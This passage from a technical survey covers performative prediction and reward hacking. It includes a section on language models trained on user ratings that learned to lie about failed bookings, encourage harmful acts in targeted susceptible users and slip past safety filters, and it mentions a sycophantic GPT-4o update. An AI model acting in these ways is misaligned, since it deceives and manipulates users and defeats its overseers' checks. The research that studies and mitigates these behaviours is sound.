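On the stable model's data, moving a distance d away from the stable model raises the expected loss by at least γd²/2. The move also changes the data, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's expected loss is no higher than the stable model's, so the decrease must be at least as large as the increase, and d is therefore at most 2Lε/γ. For the bank's move from 0.6 to 1, the increase is 0.16 and the decrease is 0.20, so the expected loss falls by 0.04.

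This guarantee is useful only when feedback is weak. Suppose the chance of default were 0.15 + 0.7θ. Retraining would still converge, since εβ/γ is 0.7, and it would settle at a correct forecast of 0.5. But the performative risk would be 0.15 + 0.4θ − 0.4θ², which is highest at the stable forecast, where it is 0.25, and lowest at forecasts of 0 and 1, where it is 0.15. The distance limit of 0.7 still holds, but it is not very informative because forecasts must lie between 0 and 1 anyway.

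The shape of this curve also makes the optimum hard to find. A search that follows the slope downhill ends at 0 if it starts just below 0.5, and at 1 if it starts just above. In more complicated cases, one end of the curve can be much worse than the other, and the search may stop there.

A bank that knows ε can at least narrow the search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how to use data from one deployment to bound the performative risk of other models. After deploying 0.6 in the original example, the bank can calculate that a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.60 on the existing data. The change in the data could lower this by at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the forecast's performative risk is at least 0.30 and the bank can reject it without deploying it. The bank can rule out every forecast below 0.1 in the same way. For a forecast of 1, the performative risk could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60,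 so the bank would have to test that forecast or one near it, which could harm real borrowers.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between fitting the data and steering them corresponds to two parts of the performative risk. Let φ be the model in use now, and write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of θ on a distribution D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ].

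The first term is the loss on current data, and making it small is *learning*. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by moving the data, and making it negative is *steering*. The table applies this decomposition to the bank when its current forecast is 0.6.

| New forecast | Resulting chance of default | Loss on current data | Effect of steering | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
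| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Retraining minimises loss only on the current data, because it holds the data distribution fixed while searching for a model. Some other training procedures also respond to changes in loss caused by the deployed model shifting that distribution.

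Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain how steering can reduce expected squared error. At a forecast of 0.6, the error term is zero and the uncertainty is 0.24. A forecast of 1 has an error term of 0.04, but it makes borrowers more predictable by raising the chance of the event from 60% to 80%, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.16. Choosing the inaccurate forecast is optimal because the total loss falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

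The bank example is extreme because its feedback coefficient is 0.5. In that model, the optimal forecast is always 0 or 1 when the coefficient is 0.5 or higher. Weaker feedback causes less distortion. If the chance of default were 0.45 + 0.25θ, the stable forecast would still be 0.6, but the optimal forecast would be 0.65. At the optimal forecast, the actual chance of default would be 0.6125, and the loss would be only about 0.001 lower than at the stable forecast.

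A lower loss need not mean a better outcome either. In the original example, it comes with more defaults. For a safer group of borrowers, whose chance of default is 0.2 + 0.5θ, the performative risk is 0.2 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast is 0.4, while the optimal forecast is 0, which gives the borrowers the lowest interest rate and cuts their default rate from 40% to 20%. At their optimal forecasts, both groups have a loss of 0.20, even though 80% of the original group default and only 20% of the safer group do, because squared error depends on how predictable the defaults are and not on how many there are.

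Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can be restated as reinforcement learning, where the action is the choice of model to deploy and the reward is the negative of the loss. If the bank's real aim is accurate forecasts or fewer defaults, performative risk is a proxy for it, and minimising that proxy can do harm even though the bank measures its loss without error. Kehrenberg and colleagues connect some performative effects with Goodhart's law, such as applicants rearranging their finances to get a better credit score. But they note that data can also change without manipulation, as when drivers follow a traffic forecast.

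How much a firm can gain by steering depends on its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called *performative power*, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. A traffic service with millions of users has more of this power than a small one because it could redirect much of a city's traffic. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the benefit of steering is at most a constant times the firm's performative power. In a simple economic model, competition between just two firms that offer perfect substitutes reduces each firm's power to zero.

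Changing the loss can also reduce the incentive. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, provided that the report can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the report can affect a yes-or-no outcome, but only to a bounded degree, some scoring rules make the best report arbitrarily close to one that matches the outcome's probability after the report is made.

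One such rule for the bank gives a score of e^(kθ) × (1 + k(1 − θ)) after a default and e^(kθ) × (1 − kθ) after a repayment, where higher scores are better. The best forecast is then 0.6 + 1/k, which is 0.65 for k = 20 and 0.61 for k = 100. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule gives a general guarantee of this kind when there are more than two possible outcomes.

### A signal that does not depend on the model

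The convergence theorem covers only weak feedback, but Hardt shows that retraining can also behave well when feedback is strong. His analysis assumes that the average outcome for an item x is

α f*(x) + β h(x),

where h(x) is the deployed prediction and β, in a new meaning, is the strength of the feedback. The function f* is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and α is its strength. In his example, the outcome is how long a visitor watches a video, and the stable signal might be the video's quality.

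Suppose two videos would get 3 minutes and 1 minute of viewing without promotion, and each predicted minute adds 2 minutes because videos with higher predictions are displayed more prominently. The first model wrongly predicts 0 minutes for the better video and 5 for the worse one. Successive rounds of ordinary retraining change the predictions to 3 and 11, then 9 and 23, then 21 and 47. The predictions grow without limit, and the worse video stays ahead.

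Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty, δ times the squared prediction, to the squared error. Each round then produces

new prediction = (α f* + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ),

which converges if and only if β is smaller in size than 1 + δ, except when training happens to start at the end point. With δ = 4, the two predictions are 0.6 and 2.2 after one round, 0.84 and 1.08 after two, and 0.94 and 0.63 after three, so the better video is now ahead. They tend to 1 and 1/3, in the same ratio as the unpromoted viewing times.

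The penalty works by adding curvature to the loss, which the convergence theorem also requires. But it also makes the predictions too low. At the end, visitors watch the better video for 5 minutes, but the model predicts 1 minute. The penalised model is therefore suitable for ranking videos but not for forecasting viewing times.

If the bank needs correct numbers, it can calculate the stable forecast after two rounds. Its forecasts of 0, 0.30 and 0.45 rise by 0.30 and then by 0.15, so the feedback is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. The part that doesn't depend on the forecast is 0.30, so the stable forecast is 0.30/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. For the videos, where the feedback is 2, the same calculation gives −3 and −1 minutes as the only stable predictions without a penalty. These are impossible and rank the videos in the wrong order.

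If only the ranking matters, the service can instead rescale each set of predictions to a fixed overall size before deployment. Hardt proves that the direction of the predictions then approaches that of the stable signal under positive feedback of any strength, unless the two start in exactly opposite directions. Convergence slows as the feedback gets stronger. If the model's own influence accounts for 90% of the outcome and the signal for 10%, a measure of the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by at least 10% per round, so it falls to a tenth of its initial value within about 22 rounds.

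These conclusions depend on feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose promotion added no minutes for the better video but 4 minutes per predicted minute for the worse one. With δ = 4, the predictions would settle at 0.6 and 1, and the worse video would rank higher. Hardt's analysis also proves convergence when feedback varies between items, but no longer to the ranking that the stable signal gives.

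The main results also assume unlimited data in which every kind of item keeps appearing. A service that stops showing videos with low predictions would violate the second condition. The calculation from two rounds fails if the signal or the feedback changes between them. A stable signal also isn't necessarily quality, since it would include the appeal of a misleading title that attracts viewers wherever the video appears.

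Hardt's result on model-generated text has the same form, with real text as the stable signal.

### Learning from people who react

A job centre or a bank usually has data on only some of the people its model will affect, and those people may react before the model reaches the rest. Rodemann and colleagues bound the generalisation gap in this situation. They assume that the loss is strongly convex and smooth, and that the data respond continuously to the model and to their own previous state. Unlike Hardt, they don't assume any particular form for the response.

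When only the sample reacts to the deployed model, the bound has two parts: a sampling term that shrinks as the number of people n grows, and a term that grows with m/n, where m is the largest number of people whose data change in any round. More data therefore cannot bring the bound to zero unless m/n also goes to zero. Repeated retraining can make the bound worse, and with strong feedback the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

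The bounds are looser when the population also reacts to the model. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite. For example, a navigation company might test its app in San Francisco, where drivers follow its predictions and so confirm them, and then release it across the Bay Area, where drivers avoid the routes it recommends. The app would look accurate in the test, but that result would give little information about its accuracy in the wider release.

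Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. They fitted a model to predict long-term unemployment for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic changed for 1,816 of them (3.0%). The bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the model's expected log loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the changed sample by at most 0.30. The sampling term contributes 0.01 of this difference and the reactions contribute 0.29.

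This is a wide margin, since a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69. Collecting more records would hardly narrow the margin. Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Some of the 1,816 changes may have been unrelated to any prediction.

Rodemann and colleagues also simulated a policy for 41,585 newly unemployed people. In the simulation, the job centre trains those with the highest predicted risk, and everyone it trains finds work. As the share in training rises from 1% to 50%, the bound on the generalisation gap grows. They call this a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. Training helps the people at highest risk, but the centre no longer observes whether they would have stayed unemployed without it, as it would if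 it trained nobody.

The simulation is weaker evidence for this trade-off than the argument itself. It shows an upper limit on the gap growing, which happens because the formula for the limit contains the share of people who change. The actual gap could stay small if people responded in a simple way that the centre could learn. In the bank's example, every borrower reacts to the forecast, yet two rounds of retraining are enough to work out the response exactly. Rodemann and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the response, so their bounds have to allow for the worst possible response.

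They advise deploying the model fitted before anyone reacted, which has the tightest bound, and using the later data to estimate how many people will react. With 1,816 changes among 60,147 people, the share in the whole population is below about 3.1% with 95% confidence. This estimate requires a random sample, so a trial in Bavaria alone could give a misleading figure for the rest of Germany.

Acting on predictions can also hide outcomes. The bank in the example lends to everyone, but a real bank sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts. If it wrongly rejects a group of applicants, its later data won't show that they would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on the observed cases can undermine the guarantee of convergence to a stable model.

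## When training rewards a system for changing its users or its data

Each round of the bank's retraining compares models only on existing data, so the forecast settles at 0.6, even though a forecast of 1 would have a lower loss once deployed. A system learns to change its data only if its training signal credits an output for its effect on later data.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news service that predicts clicks can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, however capable it was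 and however long it trained.

Such shifts can be desirable. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a harmful case. Doctors who see a high predicted risk of death may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look right. Training that rewarded this accuracy would reward the model for causing deaths.

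### Four ways to train the same predictor

In the simplest test that Krueger and colleagues devised, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be 0 at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1 and the two squared errors are added, a learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average loss of 2 per step. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second adds about 0.25 to its loss on the first but has no loss on the second, so its average loss is about 1.25.

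On a fixed dataset, the learner can do no better than predict 0, because the recorded numbers stay the same whatever it predicts. Repeated retraining leads to the same answer. Although the numbers now respond to the predictions, each update only selects the prediction that would have had the lowest loss on the latest numbers, and 0 has a lower loss on those than 0.5. The update does not reward an earlier prediction for having made the second number zero.

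An outer loop changes this. It trains several learners, compares their later performance, and keeps the better ones. A learner that happens to predict just over 0.5 will have a later loss of 1.25 instead of 2, so the outer loop tends to keep it, even though the loss function has not changed.

Reinforcement learning over long interactions explicitly credits a prediction for reducing later loss. With a discount factor of γ, a prediction just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss now and cuts the discounted loss at the next step by γ, so it lowers the total if γ is above 0.25. A myopic agent, for which γ is 0, gains nothing from this prediction.

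Engineers can also train a predictor in a way that credits it for changing its data. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use gradient descent to reduce the performative risk. Unlike retraining, these methods can reach the optimal model, but they require some knowledge of the distribution map or assumptions about it. One of them uses the same estimator as policy gradient training.

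Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also show that an institution can lower its loss further by showing people one model and using another. In the bank example, the lowest performative risk is 0.20, at a forecast of 1, which is too high because the actual chance of default is 0.8. If the bank set interest rates by a published forecast of 1 but kept a private forecast of 0.8, its loss would be 0.16, because it could steer borrowers and still forecast accurately. The researchers also consider institutions that include the deception's harm to users in their own objective, and conclude that this is not enough to protect users.

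### What the outer loop changed in the experiments

Krueger and colleagues used an outer loop called population-based training. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Large populations trained with this loop often exploited the shift in the prediction test, while learners trained without it almost never did.

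A second test used a myopic agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −½, but a myopic agent should still defect because it considers only the current reward. Agents trained by policy gradient alone defected. Agents trained with the outer loop often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

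The researchers then tried a different outer loop, which adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over several steps. This also produced cooperation, except when the period was a single step, as one would expect if credit for later rewards causes the cooperation. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared rewards at a single step. An agent that switches to defection earns ½ once and then −½ on each further step that it defects, while steady cooperators earn 0. A comparison at one step therefore usually favours the cooperators, even though it includes no later rewards.

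Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, sometimes failed for a similar reason without any outer loop. Agents usually repeat their last action, so the estimate for defecting comes mostly from steps that follow a defection, and the estimate for cooperating from steps that follow cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time even though the discount factor γ was 0. Without a particular starting condition, the agent always learned to defect, but setting γ to 0 still does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

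As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner there gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with replacement at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Every Q-learning run passed with context swapping.

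The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article a reader would choose and put one article at the top of the page. Seeing an article there always increased the reader's interest in that type. Readers also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. After a few hundred steps, the readers were typically all of one type.

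With the outer loop, the networks became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The faster learning does not fully explain the change in interests. Above 60% accuracy, networks trained with the outer loop had changed their readers' interests more than equally accurate networks trained without it, though below 60% they had changed them less. Context swapping did not help here. The copies of the readership diverge, so a learner that moves between them faces a different prediction problem each time.

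The researchers built the shifts into all three environments, so the results don't measure how large such shifts are in practice. The recommender results held only in some settings where the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. But the experiments do show that engineers can keep the same loss function, change only how they select models, and get a system that exploits its influence.

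### Forecasters who are paid for accuracy

A forecaster who receives a payment after each outcome has the same kind of incentive as a learner in an outer loop. Proper scoring rules do not guarantee honesty when forecasts can affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where exactly one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. This can happen even when the outcome always moves less than the forecast does. For smooth responses drawn at random from a broad family, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

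For squared error, the size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Let p be the forecast and q the resulting chance of the event, and suppose that q rises by α for each unit rise in p. Raising p by a small amount d has two effects on the expected loss. It adds 2(p − q)d, because p moves further above q. It also makes the event more likely by αd, and the loss is p² − (1−p)² = 2p − 1 lower if the event happens, so the expected loss falls by α(2p − 1)d. At the best forecast between 0 and 1 these effects cancel, which gives

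p − q = α × (p − ½).

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that there will be a run on a bank, and the actual chance of a run is then 0.56 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is 70%, because publishing it makes the actual chance 70%. But the forecast with the best expected score is 76.7%, which raises the actual chance to only 71.3%. Exaggerating improves the expected score because it makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual chance is never more than α/2, where α is the coefficient on p. Here α is 0.2, so the limit is 10 percentage points.

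Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes, with 948 randomly generated responses. The Euclidean distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, and in half the cases it was between 0.04 and 0.14. These figures show that substantial errors are possible with a standard rule, but because the responses were artificial, they don't show how large the errors are for real forecasters.

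The exponential scoring rule in the previous section can make the error as small as desired for yes-or-no questions, but it penalises misreports very unevenly. With k = 100, a given misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 17 million times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on this rule might therefore forecast poorly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similarly strong guarantee must have penalties that vary this steeply. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also shows that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem within a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

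Another solution is to give the system no credit for influencing the outcome, as in repeated retraining. If retraining leaves a forecast unchanged, that forecast is honest. Prediction markets have a similar effect if each trader is too small to affect the outcome much.

There can be several honest forecasts, and the starting point can determine which one retraining reaches. In another version of the bank-run example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if issued. Retraining that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and retraining that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but a bank run is nine times as likely under the second.

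Forecasters can also make a separate forecast for each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of COVID-19. A forecast of many cases may lead to social distancing, which prevents them. But a forecast of cases with distancing and another of cases without it can both be correct, provided that the forecasts affect cases only through the decision to distance.

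Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules can fail to reward correct conditional forecasts. Suppose that the chance of an outbreak is 50% with distancing and 90% without, and that the government chooses whichever option has the lower forecast. Honest forecasts lead to distancing and an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the chance with distancing is 95%, the government rejects distancing, so nobody tests the false claim. The other forecast, 90%, is correct and has an expected squared error of only 0.09.

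Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. One ties the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that the forecaster loses by causing a bad decision. The other scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the actual probabilities, which gives no reward for making outcomes more predictable. For the bank, one such estimate is (θ − y₁)(θ − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the outcomes for two independent borrowers. If the chance of default is p, this product averages (θ − p)². The average is 0.04 at a forecast of 1 and zero at the correct forecast of 0.6, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the outcome. In the outbreak example, this score would remove the gain from the false claim but would not penalise it.

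### Language models trained on users' ratings

Chatbot developers can use users' ratings of answers as a reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to a model that has already had safety training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the chatbot on the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

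Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. When users who wanted to drink or steal gave good ratings for encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It learned to agree strongly with extreme political views. When a booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the fourth setting, users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

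Only this last setting clearly rewards the chatbot for changing what a user does. In the other three, it mostly exploits errors that were already in the ratings, just as the writer exploits the grader's liking for bluffs. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, in which influence would have more time to increase the reward. They found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns, but training was unstable, so this is weak evidence that longer conversations are safe.

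In the setting about drinking, theft and similar temptations, the researchers then made most users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged only them. To see why, suppose encouragement raises the rating by 1 with these users and lowers it by 1 with everyone else. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 0.02. A policy that can tell users apart therefore gains from manipulating even a very small group.

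Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. But in the booking setting, the chatbot then switched from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

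The results were similar with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated ratings are unrealistic, particularly in the setting where users take risks, but argue that a small minority of real users who rate this way would be enough. That is plausible for flattery, but we can't tell from the experiments how common such users are, or whether they are as easy to identify as the simulated ones were.

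In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become too flattering. The company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's pre-release checks.

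### Which preferences define the true reward

So far, the true reward has been a fixed standard, even when nobody could observe it. A system that can change what people want can also change that standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially objects to them and would rate each one −100. After the first recommendation, he becomes a believer and rates them +100.

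If a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them converts him, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. It breaks even over two steps and comes out ahead over three or more. Its regret then depends on which of Bob's preferences are used to calculate it. Three such recommendations are worth −300 by his original preferences, which is worse than making none, but +300 by his new ones, which is the best possible total. More accurate measurement would not remove this disagreement, because both ratings accurately report what he wants at the time.

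Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases with two possible sets of preferences, influencing the user is optimal over a long enough horizon if the changed preferences allow a higher average reward. Shortening the horizon does not fully solve the problem, because a myopic system would choose clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid. Clickbait gets an immediate click but lowers the user's trust in later recommendations.

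They compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | Argument for them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The person experiences each moment with those preferences | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
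| Those at the start | Later changes of mind earn the system nothing | Can lock in early preferences, or serve them at the person's later expense |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Allows for natural change | Gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still reward influence |
| Those at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Rules out manipulation | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
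| Those at the present moment, with later rewards ignored | Gives no credit for later effects | Makes the system less capable and still rewards clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Gives a clear standard | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| All those the person could come to have | Permits only what none of them rates below inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

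Carroll and colleagues suggest that some current methods already implement one of these answers implicitly. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to using users' preferences at each moment. Chatbots are usually trained on human comparisons, which resembles using final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

A system that serves its user's initial preferences can't increase its reward by altering them, but it can still leave the user worse off. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. The system makes him a poet and keeps him one, and he is unhappy from then on. Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and convert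 him back if he changes his mind.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the last answer in the table, lets a tutor or a therapy chatbot change people as long as every version of the person would accept the result. In Bob's case the two versions disagree, so the system must do nothing. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone can't determine which changes are legitimate.

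A good assistant may be possible even when its users' wishes change, since people help friends whose wishes change without any theory of what would be optimal. An assistant might likewise make compromises that most people find acceptable. But the regret bounds for proxy rewards require a single true reward, so designers who want to apply them to a system that can change its users must first decide whether to use the user's judgement from before or after the change.

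## Methods that restore a guarantee, and what each assumes

The regret bound for a proxy reward gives no useful guarantee once a policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gave. Most remedies keep the policy close to the reference policy, but they differ in how they measure the distance and what they assume about the proxy's errors. Another approach is to let the policy move away from the reference policy and have people rate its new answers.

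### A penalty on KL divergence

The most common remedy is to choose a strength β and look for the policy that maximises

average mark − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

For a single question the solution has a closed form:

π(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(mark of a / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute the formula into the objective. The value for any policy is then β log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the solution, so it is highest when the two are the same.

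The formula multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(difference in marks / β). The grader marks a bluff two points above a correct answer, so tuning at β = 2 multiplies the odds of a bluff against a correct answer by 2.7. The factor is 55 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.2.

The penalty fails so quickly because KL divergence puts little weight on very large increases in an answer's probability. The policy that always gives the one-in-10,000 flawed answer has a KL divergence of only 9.2, although its coverage coefficient is 10,000. The mismatch can be worse with heavy-tailed rewards.

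A small KL divergence limits how far true return can fall, because the earlier limit on gains, the range of the reward times sqrt(KL/2), also applies to losses. To rule out a loss of more than one point on a ten-point scale, the divergence must be at most 0.02. But this limit does not make a gain more likely than a loss. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that in some problems no value of β lets the KL-penalised policy match the best achievable regret bound.

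### A lower bound from correlation

Designers usually trust a proxy because it has correlated with the true reward in the behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by defining a *correlated proxy* as one that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over state-action pairs drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount.

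To derive their bound, we standardise each reward by subtracting its mean under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives Z for the true reward and Ẑ for the proxy. The means of Z and Ẑ under a tuned policy are its true gain G and its proxy gain Ĝ, measured in standard deviations.

Now consider the difference Ẑ − ρZ. Under the reference policy its average is zero and its variance is 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². Under the tuned policy its average is Ĝ − ρG. If w is the ratio of the two occupancy measures, that average also equals the reference policy's average of (w − 1) × (Ẑ − ρZ). The mean square of w − 1 is the chi-squared divergence χ², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

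Ĝ − ρG ≤ sqrt( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ),

and therefore

G ≥ [ Ĝ − sqrt( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) ] / ρ.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and tuning raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. The square root of 1 − 0.8² is 0.6. At a divergence of 4, the guaranteed true gain is (1.5 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. At a divergence of 16, the formula gives (1.5 − 0.6 × 4) / 0.8 = −1.125, which allows a loss of up to 1.125 standard deviations. For this proxy gain, the formula guarantees a true gain only when the divergence is below 6.25.

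A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, even though the bound divides by ρ, because the proxy gain can never exceed the square root of χ². At a divergence of 4, the largest true gain the bound can guarantee is 1.0 standard deviation for a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.31 for a correlation of 0.3.

In the running example, the correlation between marks and true rewards on the reference policy's answers is 0.94. For best-of-2, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.03 points, and the actual gain is 1.35. For best-of-100, the bound allows a loss of up to 2.72, and the actual loss is 2.65.

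The bound also suggests how strong a penalty should be. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy return equal to the product of the square root of χ², the proxy's standard deviation and sqrt(1 − ρ²). With this penalty, the writer's best policy answers correctly 96.7% of the time and bluffs 3.3% of the time, and its true return is 7.74.

Setting this strength requires an estimate of ρ, and rare errors can make that estimate wrong. If engineers check 100 of the reference policy's answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a bluff. In that case, the marks match the true rewards on every answer checked, so the estimated correlation is 1. The recommended penalty is then zero, and an optimiser with no penalty always bluffs.

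The theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there are problems in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet the lower bound isn't positive for any policy. In those problems, an exact optimiser would keep the reference policy, which at least avoids reward hacking. Like the regret bound, the theorem also requires that the tuned policy do only things the reference policy sometimes did.

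### Small changes that add up over many steps

Developers of language models usually penalise divergence between action probabilities, whereas the theorem concerns divergence between occupancy measures. The two divergences are the same when each conversation is one question and one answer, but they can be very different over longer tasks.

Suppose an agent starts in a safe situation and at each step can leave it permanently. The reference policy leaves with probability 0.001 and the tuned policy with probability 0.002. With a discount factor of 0.999, the share of the occupancy measure in the safe situation falls from one half to one third. Yet the KL divergence between the two policies' choices in that situation is only 0.0004.

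Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem affects a broad family of penalties on the average divergence between action choices, including KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward. The result depends on averaging the divergence over steps. If the divergence in the example is instead summed over the whole task with the same discounting, it is about 0.13, which would produce a noticeable penalty.

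Occupancy measures are hard to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between them from a classifier's confidence. They train the classifier to distinguish the tuned policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's. They then subtract from the proxy reward an amount that grows with the estimated ratio, update the policy, and retrain the classifier.

They tested this in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and on a language model. In the epidemic, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the insulin simulation, the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy gave priority to the cost of insulin. Pan and colleagues had made the opposite choice. For the language model, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

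| Test | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

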